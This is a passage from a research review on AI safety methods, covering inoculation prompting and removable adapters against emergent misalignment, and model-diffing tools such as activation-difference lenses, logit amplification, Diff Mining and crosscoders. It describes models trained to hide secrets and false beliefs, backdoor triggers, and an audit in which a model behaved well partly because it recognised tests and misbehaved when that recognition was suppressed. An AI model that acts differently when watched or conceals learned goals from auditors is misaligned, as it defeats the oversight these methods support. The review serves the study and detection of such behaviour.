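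Later work made the triggers weaker and easier to predict. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revived a trait most strongly were closer to the inoculation prompt in activation space. A developer might use this similarity to decide which prompts to test first.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, addressed the problem by inoculating only part of the training data. They assumed that a developer can identify clean examples, 5% of the total, that show only the wanted trait. Their method repeats these examples until they make up 25% of training and gives them varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, including negations of the inoculation prompt. The other examples get the inoculation prompt as usual. In all six of their experiments, the unwanted trait appeared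 less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. The unwanted trait still appears when a user requests it. Treating an example as clean when it contains the unwanted trait does much more harm than inoculating a clean example by mistake, so a developer in doubt should inoculate.

Replacing the description with an invented word did not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a learned token as the cue during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, every prompt containing the token increased misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often did not prevent the increase.

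### Putting the trait in a removable adapter

Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter in June 2026. They first train this inoculation adapter on data showing only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task data, which contains both traits. Leaving out scaling factors, the output of an adapted matrix W during this second stage is

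Wx + B_u A_u x + B_t A_t x,

where u marks the frozen adapter carrying the unwanted trait and t the task adapter. Only A_t and B_t change. Afterwards the developer deletes B_u A_u and keeps the task adapter.

In one experiment, the task data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The goal was to teach the model to answer in French without causing emergent misalignment. The inoculation adapter was trained on none of the task data, only on 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers a language model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. Adapters trained on the task's own prompts worked no better on average.

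The plain adapter applies the unwanted trait at full strength to every token, including those where the task data does not show it. A gated version learns where to apply it. For each token, a gate computes

g = σ(Gx + c),

a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the adapter's ranks, where training sets G and c. The adapter then contributes B_u(g ⊙ A_u x), with ⊙ meaning multiplication entry by entry. A third version, with complementary gates, also multiplies A_t x by 1 − g. When the gate lets the unwanted trait through, it reduces the task adapter's contribution, so the task adapter learns less from that token. The gates disappear after training along with the inoculation adapter.

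To compare methods across experiments, Riché and colleagues put both traits on a common scale. Let D be the amount of the wanted trait after training and U the amount of the unwanted one:

D̃ = (D − D_original) / (D_safe − D_original)

Ũ = (U − U_original) / (U_harmful − U_original)

Here "safe" means ordinary training on a clean version of the data, and "harmful" means ordinary training on the mixed data. Both values are limited to between 0 and 1, and a method's score is D̃ − Ũ. Suppose clean training raises the use of French from 0% to 90%, and mixed training raises misalignment from 0% to 40%. A method that ends with 72% French and 10% misalignment scores 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. A method that prevents all learning scores 0, so it does not look like a success. But because Ũ cannot go below 0, the score cannot detect when a method pushes a trait below its original level.

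They used nine experiments on models from five families. On average, each type of adapter offered a different compromise:

| Type of adapter | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Less than with prompts or preventative steering | Most strongly of the three |
| Gated | About as much as with preventative steering | More than with preventative steering |
| Complementary gates | About as much as with ordinary training | About as much as with preventative steering |

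Inoculation prompts, preventative steering and CAFT all did worse on average than the best available compromise among the adapters, but the margins of error were wide and results varied a lot between experiments. In the four emergent misalignment experiments, Riché and colleagues favoured the older methods by choosing the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors without doing similar tuning for the adapters. On the other hand, they steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi had steered all of them in their follow-up work. They also took CAFT's directions from the inoculation adapter instead of a trial run on the task data, so they did not test the original procedure.

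The adapters' advantage was clearer for traits that a prompt cannot bring out. In one of three experiments, Llama-3.1-70B trained on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that shifted each letter by a varying amount. The model could not use this cipher on request, so asking for it in the prompt did not stop the model from learning it. With the adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. In another experiment, a safety-trained model refused to produce hate speech when prompted, and the inoculation prompt failed again. The adapters suppressed the unwanted trait in all three experiments, though only partly in the third. Preventative steering did so in two, but it required a looser rule for choosing the contrasting answers because the standard persona-vector recipe had rejected all of them.

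In the third experiment, on sycophancy in a base model, an adapter trained directly on sycophantic conversations would also have learned to follow instructions. Discarding it could have removed that skill from the finished model, so Riché and colleagues attached a temporary instruction-following adapter while they trained the one for sycophancy.

Removing an adapter should also remove the cue that the trait depends on. Riché and colleagues looked for leftover triggers in three experiments, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the task data. All four kinds of prompt revived the trait after inoculation prompting. They found no new triggers with the plain adapter and weak ones in one experiment with the gated adapter. Complementary gates left clear triggers in two experiments, though these were weaker than the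 ones left by inoculation prompting. An automated auditor searching for harmful prompts found none that made the plain or gated models significantly worse than the original. Direct requests could bring out the trait whichever method the researchers had used.

The adapters also help show why inoculation works. One explanation is that the prompt excuses the behaviour, since cheating with permission is not evidence that the model is a cheat. An adapter supplies the trait without giving permission, and it still works. This favours the explanation that training pushes the weights less towards a trait that something else already supplies, although an excuse may add to the effect of a prompt.

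### Traits that nobody thought to name

All three methods require someone to decide beforehand what to keep out. CAFT needs directions to ablate, inoculation prompting needs a description that the model will act on, and an inoculation adapter needs sample data showing the trait. Wichers and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method, and their maths experiment shows how narrow the protection can be. The training data taught Gemma 2B both to praise users and to agree with them. Using prompts that asked for praise during training reduced the praise, but most of these prompts left false agreement unchanged or increased it.

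The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also protected the model when the training data was about odd tastes in music, so Tan and colleagues did not have to foresee that such data would be harmful, only that the harm would look like malice. They also blocked a backdoor without knowing its trigger, with a prompt saying that the assistant was evil only when an unusual token appeared. But when they tried to stop a model from acquiring a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by a model with that preference, a prompt about loving birds had no effect. A prompt about hating owls worked, which suggests that mentioning owls mattered more than what the prompt said about them.

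CAFT offers the best chance of noticing an unexpected trait, because someone reads the candidate directions before training the final model. Training can still change any concept that the reader overlooks or that is not among the candidates. With adapters, the choice of sample data similarly determines which traits are suppressed. When Riché and colleagues attached an adapter carrying an unrelated trait, it suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the right adapter did, and it also reduced the wanted trait.

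They also tested a method that requires no named trait and penalises the model for drifting from its original outputs on a set of neutral prompts. It did worst overall, even though they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment. The penalty discourages any change that extends beyond the task, including the wanted trait, which was meant to extend beyond it in these experiments.

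## Reading an update from simple differences in activations and outputs (October 2025 to August 2026)

After an update, a developer may not know which trait to look for and may first need to find out what the update taught the model. Crosscoders can help, but they take a lot of compute to train and return long lists of latents to sort through. From October 2025, researchers learned a surprising amount about updates just by subtracting one model's activations or outputs from another's.

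### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ̄_j = mean of (h_after,j − h_before,j), for token position j.

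Training on cake recipes shifted a model's activations in a consistent direction even on general web text, and that direction revealed what the training was about. If the training had changed only how the model handles recipes, the average difference in activations on this text would have been close to zero.

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) reads this shift in two ways. The first converts the shift, δ̄, into words, using either the logit lens or Patchscope, which worked better. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token scores, directly to δ̄. Patchscope uses a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researcher inserts a scaled copy of δ̄ at the last token, and the model completes the pattern with a word related to the shift. The second way steers the fine-tuned model by adding αδ̄ at every token while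 it answers ordinary requests, with α as large as possible before the answers become incoherent.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test their tools on them. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees for cakes. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. At the most informative position, the average share of the top 20 Patchscope tokens that were relevant to the training ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the model and type of training. When the steered cat model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

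To check that they weren't reading too much into the tokens, the researchers gave the lens results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A separate grading model, given the correct answer, scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. The comparison agents received ordinary answers from the models but no lens results.

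| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gain is large, but a grade of 2 is weak evidence that an agent detected a change in values. For the misaligned models, an agent could earn it by noticing that the advice was bad, or just by naming the subject of the training data, such as finance, without noticing anything wrong with the model. Using the lens results alone, the agent reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

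### Why the model organisms were so easy to read

Minder and colleagues treated their success as a warning about the models they had tested. The agent did about as well when they compared the fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before any chat training. That difference also included all the effects of chat training, yet the trace of a narrow set of false facts still stood out. Ordinary chat training left almost no readable trace when they examined it separately. Training on a specialised but more varied field fell in between.

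They suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by making cake-related words more likely everywhere, even when the text is about football. More varied data should remove that shortcut, so they kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text.

Adding just one web document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. At a ratio of one to one, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much milder in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the learning of the false facts. Concept ablation during training did little to remove the trace.

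The warning applies to much of the evidence in this field, since the emergent misalignment models in the test came from Turner and colleagues, whose work helped establish that a single direction could control the behaviour. Real post-training mixes many kinds of data and goals. A direction that is easy to find after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice may be faint or spread out after a routine update, so a method that works on these test models may fail on real ones. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training of model organisms as possible without losing the intended behaviour, but they don't claim that this makes the models realistic in other respects.

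### Amplifying and counting differences in the output

A model's outputs can reveal a change too, even when the text it writes looks the same. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which Aranguri and McGrath wrote in 2025, exaggerates the change in these scores by sampling text from

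logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before).

When 5% of the medical advice in its training data was bad, a small Llama model gave a harmful answer to one test question about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, this rose to once in 30. Amplification also gave an early warning during reinforcement learning of OLMo 2 1B. After 5% of the training, the model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied once in 25. The fully trained model complied once in 100. Aranguri and McGrath point out that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can find a problem but can't measure its frequency. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a later paper by Pernice and Aranguri, estimates frequency by interpolating between the logits of a model and a less safe variant of it.

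Amplification can miss a change that is easy to see in the logits but too small to show up in sampled text. Suppose training raises the logit of "cake" by 3, which multiplies its probability by about 20 if the other logits stay the same. After a sentence about football, its probability might rise from one in ten million to one in 500,000. The word would still almost never appear in a sample, and increasing α until it did could make the rest of the text incoherent.

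Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, therefore read the logits directly. For each token v in the vocabulary and each context x, they compute

Δ^v(x) = ℓ^v_after(x) − ℓ^v_before(x),

where ℓ^v is the token's logit. They do this at the first T positions of N samples of web text. At each position they list the K tokens with the largest increases, and then count how often each token appears in the lists:

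s(v) = number of the N × T contexts in which v is among the K largest values of Δ.

The method returns the K tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues suggest K = 100 and 1,000 samples with 30 positions each, which gives 30,000 contexts. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of them. Averaging the logit differences instead of counting often gave noisy or empty results. The method doesn't require access to activations, but the researcher must be able to see both models' logits, and the models must use the same tokens.

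Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the lens on models trained with different amounts of added web text, from none (1:0) to twice as much web text as training documents (1:2). At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and an agent using them earned higher grades. This is the range in which the lens had faded, so the result matters for realistic updates. But all the models were versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents, and the comparison used the logit lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. It doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain against the stronger version. (The lens has also served as a baseline for Delta-Crosscoder.)

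A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained as an open-source replication of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. They had taught it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The most frequent token was "AI", which fits their shared subject. Other kinds of text produced tokens related to other beliefs, such as colour words from multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" from school maths problems.

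That would give an auditor a good head start, though a token gives much less information than a full statement of the belief. An auditor couldn't tell from "Kotlin" that the model believes reward models give lower scores to one particular feature of that language, or from "math" that the belief is about reassuring discouraged students. Matching such words to a list of 52 beliefs is easier than working out the beliefs from the words alone.

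The method can also detect unintended changes. Kocher and colleagues found that many of the models trained with added web text had higher logits for pornographic and vulgar words. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that further training on web text brought them back.

### Separating several changes

An update usually changes more than one thing, and a single list of tokens mixes the changes together. Kocher and colleagues tried to separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix M with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep the K largest positive logit differences in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

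M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a group of tokens, and each row of W records how strongly the groups appear in one context. If training raises baking words mostly in one set of contexts and programming words in another, the two sets of words should be in different groups.

They tested this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five groups. The first contained baking words in English and Chinese. The second contained fragments such as "Script" and "Code", and a stray "Cake". The third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents. The other two grouped word endings and words with similar formatting. "Cake" also appeared in the third and fourth groups. The two subjects were recognisable but not cleanly separated, and three of the five groups reflected the form of the text rather than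 either subject.

Cakes and code are also easy to separate because they appear in different contexts. The factorisation groups tokens by the contexts in which they rise together, so it can't separate two changes that always appear in the same contexts. A medical update that made a model more knowledgeable and more overconfident might raise both sets of words on the same questions, which would put them in one group.

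Researchers can also describe an update without looking at activations or logits. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an approach based on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described more abstract differences in behaviour. This helps in finding value changes, which can rarely be reduced to a few characteristic words. The auditor in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* also checks the differences it proposes between two models.

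### From naming an update to isolating part of it

An agent can correctly say that an update was about risky investments without anyone knowing which part of the update to take out. Minder and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how far apart these are. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original's:

h̃ = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

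P keeps the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If the original model's activation has a component of 1 along δ̄ and the fine-tuned model's has a component of 4, the replacement changes the 4 back to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. Gemma became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. The direction therefore affects what the model predicts, and replacing it removes some of what the model learned. That loss would count against the intervention if the training had taught something useful. The experiment measured only prediction, so it doesn't show whether the models still treated the false facts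 as true.

With added web text, the trace faded in Qwen and Gemma, but most of the false beliefs remained. A developer who deleted the trace, the most readable sign of the update, therefore could not assume that the model had also lost what the update taught it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* comes closer to isolating a part, because it works on the weights. Any change in a weight matrix can be written as a sum

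ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term reads its input along one direction v and writes its output along one direction u, and the terms are in order of size. The method keeps only the largest term. According to the paper, this isolates behaviours that researchers have implanted, which suggests that fine-tuning concentrates them in few directions. Removing a trait would take the reverse operation, subtracting the term and testing whether the rest of the update still works. An implanted behaviour may also be unusually concentrated for the same reason that narrow training is unusually readable. Mukherjee and colleagues had found nearly full-rank changes in ordinary models after reinforcement learning, although rank alone does not show how much of a change lies in its largest term.

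### Model diffing in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have also used model diffing on their own products. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes an audit of the model's internals before release, which the company believed was the first for a frontier model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from the model's post-training and checked that it also worked on others. Its researchers then ranked latents by how much their average activation had changed, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. They compared an early snapshot with the final model.

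Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Over the same period, the model had become more likely to say that it was being tested. Latents for "mystical", often harmful AI characters and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs had fallen, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement. The model's better behaviour could therefore have come from better values, recognising the tests, or both.

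Amplifying the difference in logits between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the remarks about testing more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. It also made the model blunter, and some of its replies to mistaken users began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thought the bluntness probably came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and that taking those efforts too far might make a model rude.

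To test how much the model's recognition of tests affected its behaviour, Anthropic steered against 14 directions that seemed related to that recognition. Four were latents from the diff, and the rest were other latents or came from contrasting pairs of prompts. On 100 invented scenarios, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the directions made these mentions less frequent, and steering against some also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength caused no misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

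The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, steering against some of the directions made the model more willing to comply with harmful instructions. In one conversation, the model ran a mine for maximum output after learning that the mine's waste was poisoning nearby villages.

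Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and called for more realistic evaluations. It could not rule out that some of the directions represented both this recognition and good behaviour itself, but thought this unlikely. The latents also only weakly predicted whether an unsteered early snapshot would misbehave. Developers who try to remove the model's habit of spotting tests risk making its behaviour worse, as suppressing the habit sometimes did in this experiment.

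Anthropic followed this audit in March 2026 with a model-diffing method from its fellows programme for finding differences that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect. A single comparison can return thousands of candidate features, as the company acknowledges in *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), so someone still has to determine which matter.

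## Crosscoders rebuilt to catch small and exclusive changes (February to August 2026)

Anthropic's "diff" tool is a redesigned crosscoder. A standard crosscoder reconstructs two models' activations from a limited number of active latents, and using one to represent the effects of a small update reduces its error very little. Suppose an activation has length 10 and an update adds a shift of 0.5 at right angles to it. Ignoring the shift adds 0.25 to the squared error, while the activation's squared length is 100. The crosscoders tested in *Delta-Crosscoder* left between 18% and 30% of the variance unexplained, so an extra error of 0.25% is small by comparison. On text that the update doesn't affect, ignoring the shift adds no error. A latent for the shift is therefore seldom among the active ones, even if the shift transforms the model's behaviour.

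### Reserving places for exclusive latents

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, introduced in February 2026 in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divides the dictionary before training begins. Some latents belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest are shared. If latent i has direction a_i in model A and b_i in model B, the two reconstructions are

ĥ_A = Σ z_i a_i, summed over the A-only and shared latents,

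ĥ_B = Σ z_i b_i, summed over the B-only and shared latents.

Training minimises the sum of the two models' squared errors. An A-only latent has a decoder norm of exactly zero in model B, so model B's errors don't affect it, and it can lower the loss by reducing model A's error alone. In a standard crosscoder, researchers must identify exclusive latents after training by their relative decoder norms, and even the most one-sided latents had a nonzero norm in the other model.

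The researchers first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the dedicated design reduced the delay. It also found more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models.

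The redesigned crosscoders usually produced more false positives. Some latents labeled exclusive represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. The researchers accept this because, in an audit, missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. False positives are a bigger problem for someone who wants to delete what an update added, because deleting a shared concept mislabeled as exclusive could remove something the model had before the update.

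### Comparing models from different families

The researchers tested the new crosscoder mainly on pairs of models from different developers. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Such models split text into tokens differently (for example, "1989" may be one token in one model and two in the other), so the researchers matched stretches of text and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them for each model.

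In Qwen, the researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending abroad. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Steering against the broad latent made it answer more truthfully, while steering towards the latent made it produce propaganda. The DeepSeek model had a similar latent. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model's answers more nationalistic, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

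The researchers unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing requests for copyrighted material. Amplifying it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals but didn't enable the model to quote the requested text, which it mostly invented.

To check that these latents were exclusive, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with a latent's direction and the second with the mapped version, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. All the political latents above and the copyright latent received the maximum exclusivity score. This means that the researchers found no matching direction in the other model with a linear map, but Llama may still have a concept of the Chinese Communist Party's views.

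Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen before steering and other tests. The results also varied across five training runs with different random seeds or sizes of the exclusive part. The broad Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times, but the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two or three runs.

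The researchers also extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama and used the shared latents to translate them into Qwen's activation space, matching each vector to the most similar latents. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users, much as the original had with Llama. However, no single latent in the dictionary was close to a persona vector. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. A trait that one persona vector captures may therefore be spread over many latents, so someone reading the dictionary one latent at a time might not recognise it.

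Anthropic suggests that the tool could be particularly useful for monitoring updates and might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but the experiments don't yet support this. Continual training requires comparing a model with its own earlier version. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the researchers ran into the problem that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described, in which the two models' exclusive latents mirror each other, and they did not resolve it.

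### Training on the difference itself

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, was designed for that comparison. It keeps the reconstruction loss and adds a second loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ z_i (t_i − b_i)‖²,

where b_i and t_i are again a latent's directions in the base and tuned models, and the sum leaves out the shared latents. In the earlier example, the shift of 0.5 was a tiny part of the activation, but it is the whole of the difference. A crosscoder that ignores it now fails completely on this part of the loss. The researchers gave the new term a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

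Three other choices support this loss:

- The crosscoder designates 20% of its latents as shared and masks them when it predicts the difference. Without the mask, slight disagreements between a shared latent's two directions could account for part of the change, and it would be scattered over latents that nobody inspects.
- Shared and non-shared latents have separate sparsity budgets, so a rare latent for the update doesn't have to compete with common ones for an active place. The non-shared budget is half the size of the shared one, which keeps the description of the change short.
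- Some of the training text consists of contrastive pairs. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and then ran both models on all the resulting text. The fine-tuned model's own answers are likely to contain the behaviour it has learned, so the models' activations should differ more on this text than on web pages.

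The contrastive pairs made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The researchers normally included the fine-tuning data too, but they found similar latents in the two cases where they left it out. This matters to an outside auditor, who usually doesn't have that data.

### Ten model organisms and partial removal

The ten model organisms were of the same kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six misaligned models, two with false beliefs, one hiding the word "gold" in the guessing game, and one with a preference for cats. For each, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms and tested them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. They found a latent with the expected effect in all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four or five for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders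 (the paper gives both counts for one of them). The comparison did not include the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

The claimed false-positive rate of zero is based on counting a method as wrong only if none of the latents it offers for a model has the expected effect. In most cases, only the top latent of the three caused the behaviour, and the other two had no consistent effect. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama, and no latent stood out. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no harmless differences that the crosscoder could mistake for important ones.

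Adding a latent's direction to the original model usually reproduced what fine-tuning had taught. For example, the original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, but said they do when the researchers steered it with the cake latent. Results for the cat model were weaker, as steering the original model with the cat latent produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

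In the misaligned models, subtracting the main latent reduced misalignment, but by less than adding it to the original model increased it. The researchers think this latent mainly amplifies harmful answers and is less able to suppress them. OpenAI's work on GPT-4o suggests another reason. Fine-tuning there had also weakened a latent for the ordinary assistant, and subtracting a harmful direction would not restore it. One of the false-fact models was trained to believe that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. With the crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, negative steering sometimes failed to remove that claim.

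The misaligned models had a second strong latent, for refusal. Steering towards it made the models refuse harmless requests, and steering against it made them comply with harmful ones. Deleting everything on the list of changes could therefore weaken the model's safeguards.

The number of latents to delete also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the researchers enlarged it from about 18,000 latents to about 114,000, one or two broad latents for misalignment became roughly six narrower ones. In one misaligned Qwen model, the main latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with persona directions for that model. This was the highest of any latent and well above chance, but crosscoders and persona vectors would still subtract very different directions from the model.

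The Activation Difference Lens found about as much as the crosscoder with a simpler method. To compare the two, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the texts and steered answers for each crosscoder latent and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its answers scored about the same as the lens's best published results on misalignment and false facts, the same on the guessing game, and lower on the preference for cats. The lens's results came from an agent that could also question the models, which makes the crosscoder's scores from a static list of latents more impressive. But the crosscoder requires training first, whereas the lens needs only an average of activation differences over ordinary text. The model organisms also came from the kinds of narrow training that Minder and colleagues had found unusually easy to identify from activations.

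### A learned skill in and around one latent

Neither of these papers measured how much of a newly learned ability ends up in the exclusive part of the dictionary. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues examined this for tool use in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (June 2026). They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned through reinforcement learning to make tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format that name a program and the values to pass to it.

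They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with dedicated latents and 12 without, on equal amounts of web text and tool-use examples. The crosscoders had 8,192 or 16,384 latents, of which 45, 90 or 160 could be active at once. In those with dedicated latents, each model's exclusive part was 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary. Half the runs of each size also penalised activity in the exclusive latents.

Shportko and colleagues first replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. They measured tool correctness, the share of 100 test prompts on which the model named one of the available tools. The trained model's score rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%, and it improved with all 48 crosscoders. This is surprising because the reconstruction is an imperfect copy of the original activations. They suggest that the crosscoder discards noise and keeps the few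 latents that matter for tool calls. Another possibility is that a crosscoder trained largely on tool-use examples shifts the activations towards those typical of tool use.

The base model's score rose too, from 0% to 6.8%, although nobody had trained it to use tools. Shportko and colleagues call this capability spillover. The base model named suitable tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. They infer that the shared latents carry some of the ability to choose a tool, while the format depends on latents exclusive to the trained model. The average spillover was 6.1 points with the dedicated crosscoders and 8.9 with the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

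Next they steered the trained model. For a chosen set of latents S, they replaced h with

h + Σ (α − 1) z_i a_i, summed over S,

where a_i is the latent's direction in the trained model, so α = 32 makes a latent's contribution 32 times as large. Steering a single exclusive latent at layer 13 with this strength raised tool correctness by 65 points. The table gives the best gain for each group of latents, with the number of latents steered in brackets.

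| Latents steered | Best gain with fewer than 10 latents | Best gain with any number |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the trained model | 65.0 points (1) | 65.0 points (1) |
| Shared | 47.5 points (5) | 62.5 points (38) |
| Exclusive and shared together | 35.0 points (9) | not given |
| Standard crosscoder, all latents | 57.5 points (2) | 70.0 points (33) |

The dedicated design concentrated the effect in fewer latents but did not make it larger, since a standard crosscoder did as well using 33 latents. Steering exclusive and shared latents together did worse than steering either kind alone, probably because their directions overlap and interfere. A single latent gave a gain of at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested, so the result was not limited to layer 13.

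These figures are imprecise because each comes from only 40 prompts. The 65-point figure has a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 82 points. It is also the best result from many combinations of latents and strengths, and Shportko and colleagues did not retest that combination on new prompts.

A tool call also raises the score whether or not it is sensible. In the example Shportko and colleagues show, the prompt listed seven tools but contained no clear request. Without steering, the model output a question about what the user wanted. With steering, it generated a made-up request to split a list of numbers into pairs and called the right tool for that, which counted as a success. The latent responds mainly to the markers that surround tool calls, so it may represent the format more than any understanding of tools. Shportko and colleagues say they measured a propensity to make tool calls and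 don't claim that the base model lacked the ability. They did not test how well the base model could do with better prompts.

### A filter, not a container

The shared latents carried some of what distinguished the trained model's tool use, so the exclusive latents did not contain all of it. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive part works as a filter, which collects the most distinctive traces of the training and lets the rest through, and not as a sink, which would hold everything. A sink would be possible only if the new ability were orthogonal to everything the two models share.

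The spillover is evidence for this, and so is the effect of the penalty on exclusive latents. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, adding the penalty reduced the trained model's average gain from reconstruction from 34.8 to 25.8 points. With 10% reserved, the gain fell from 35.2 to 32.0. They attribute this to the penalty pushing information about tools into the shared latents, where it helps the trained model less and becomes available to the base model.

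The evidence for the second half of that explanation is weak. In averages of their full results, the penalty raised spillover from 6.5 to 9.5 points with 10% reserved and from 4.2 to 4.7 with 5%, but lowered it from 6.5 to 5.5 with 3%. Each average covers only six crosscoders, and individual results varied widely. The evidence for spillover is stronger, since it appeared in most of the runs.

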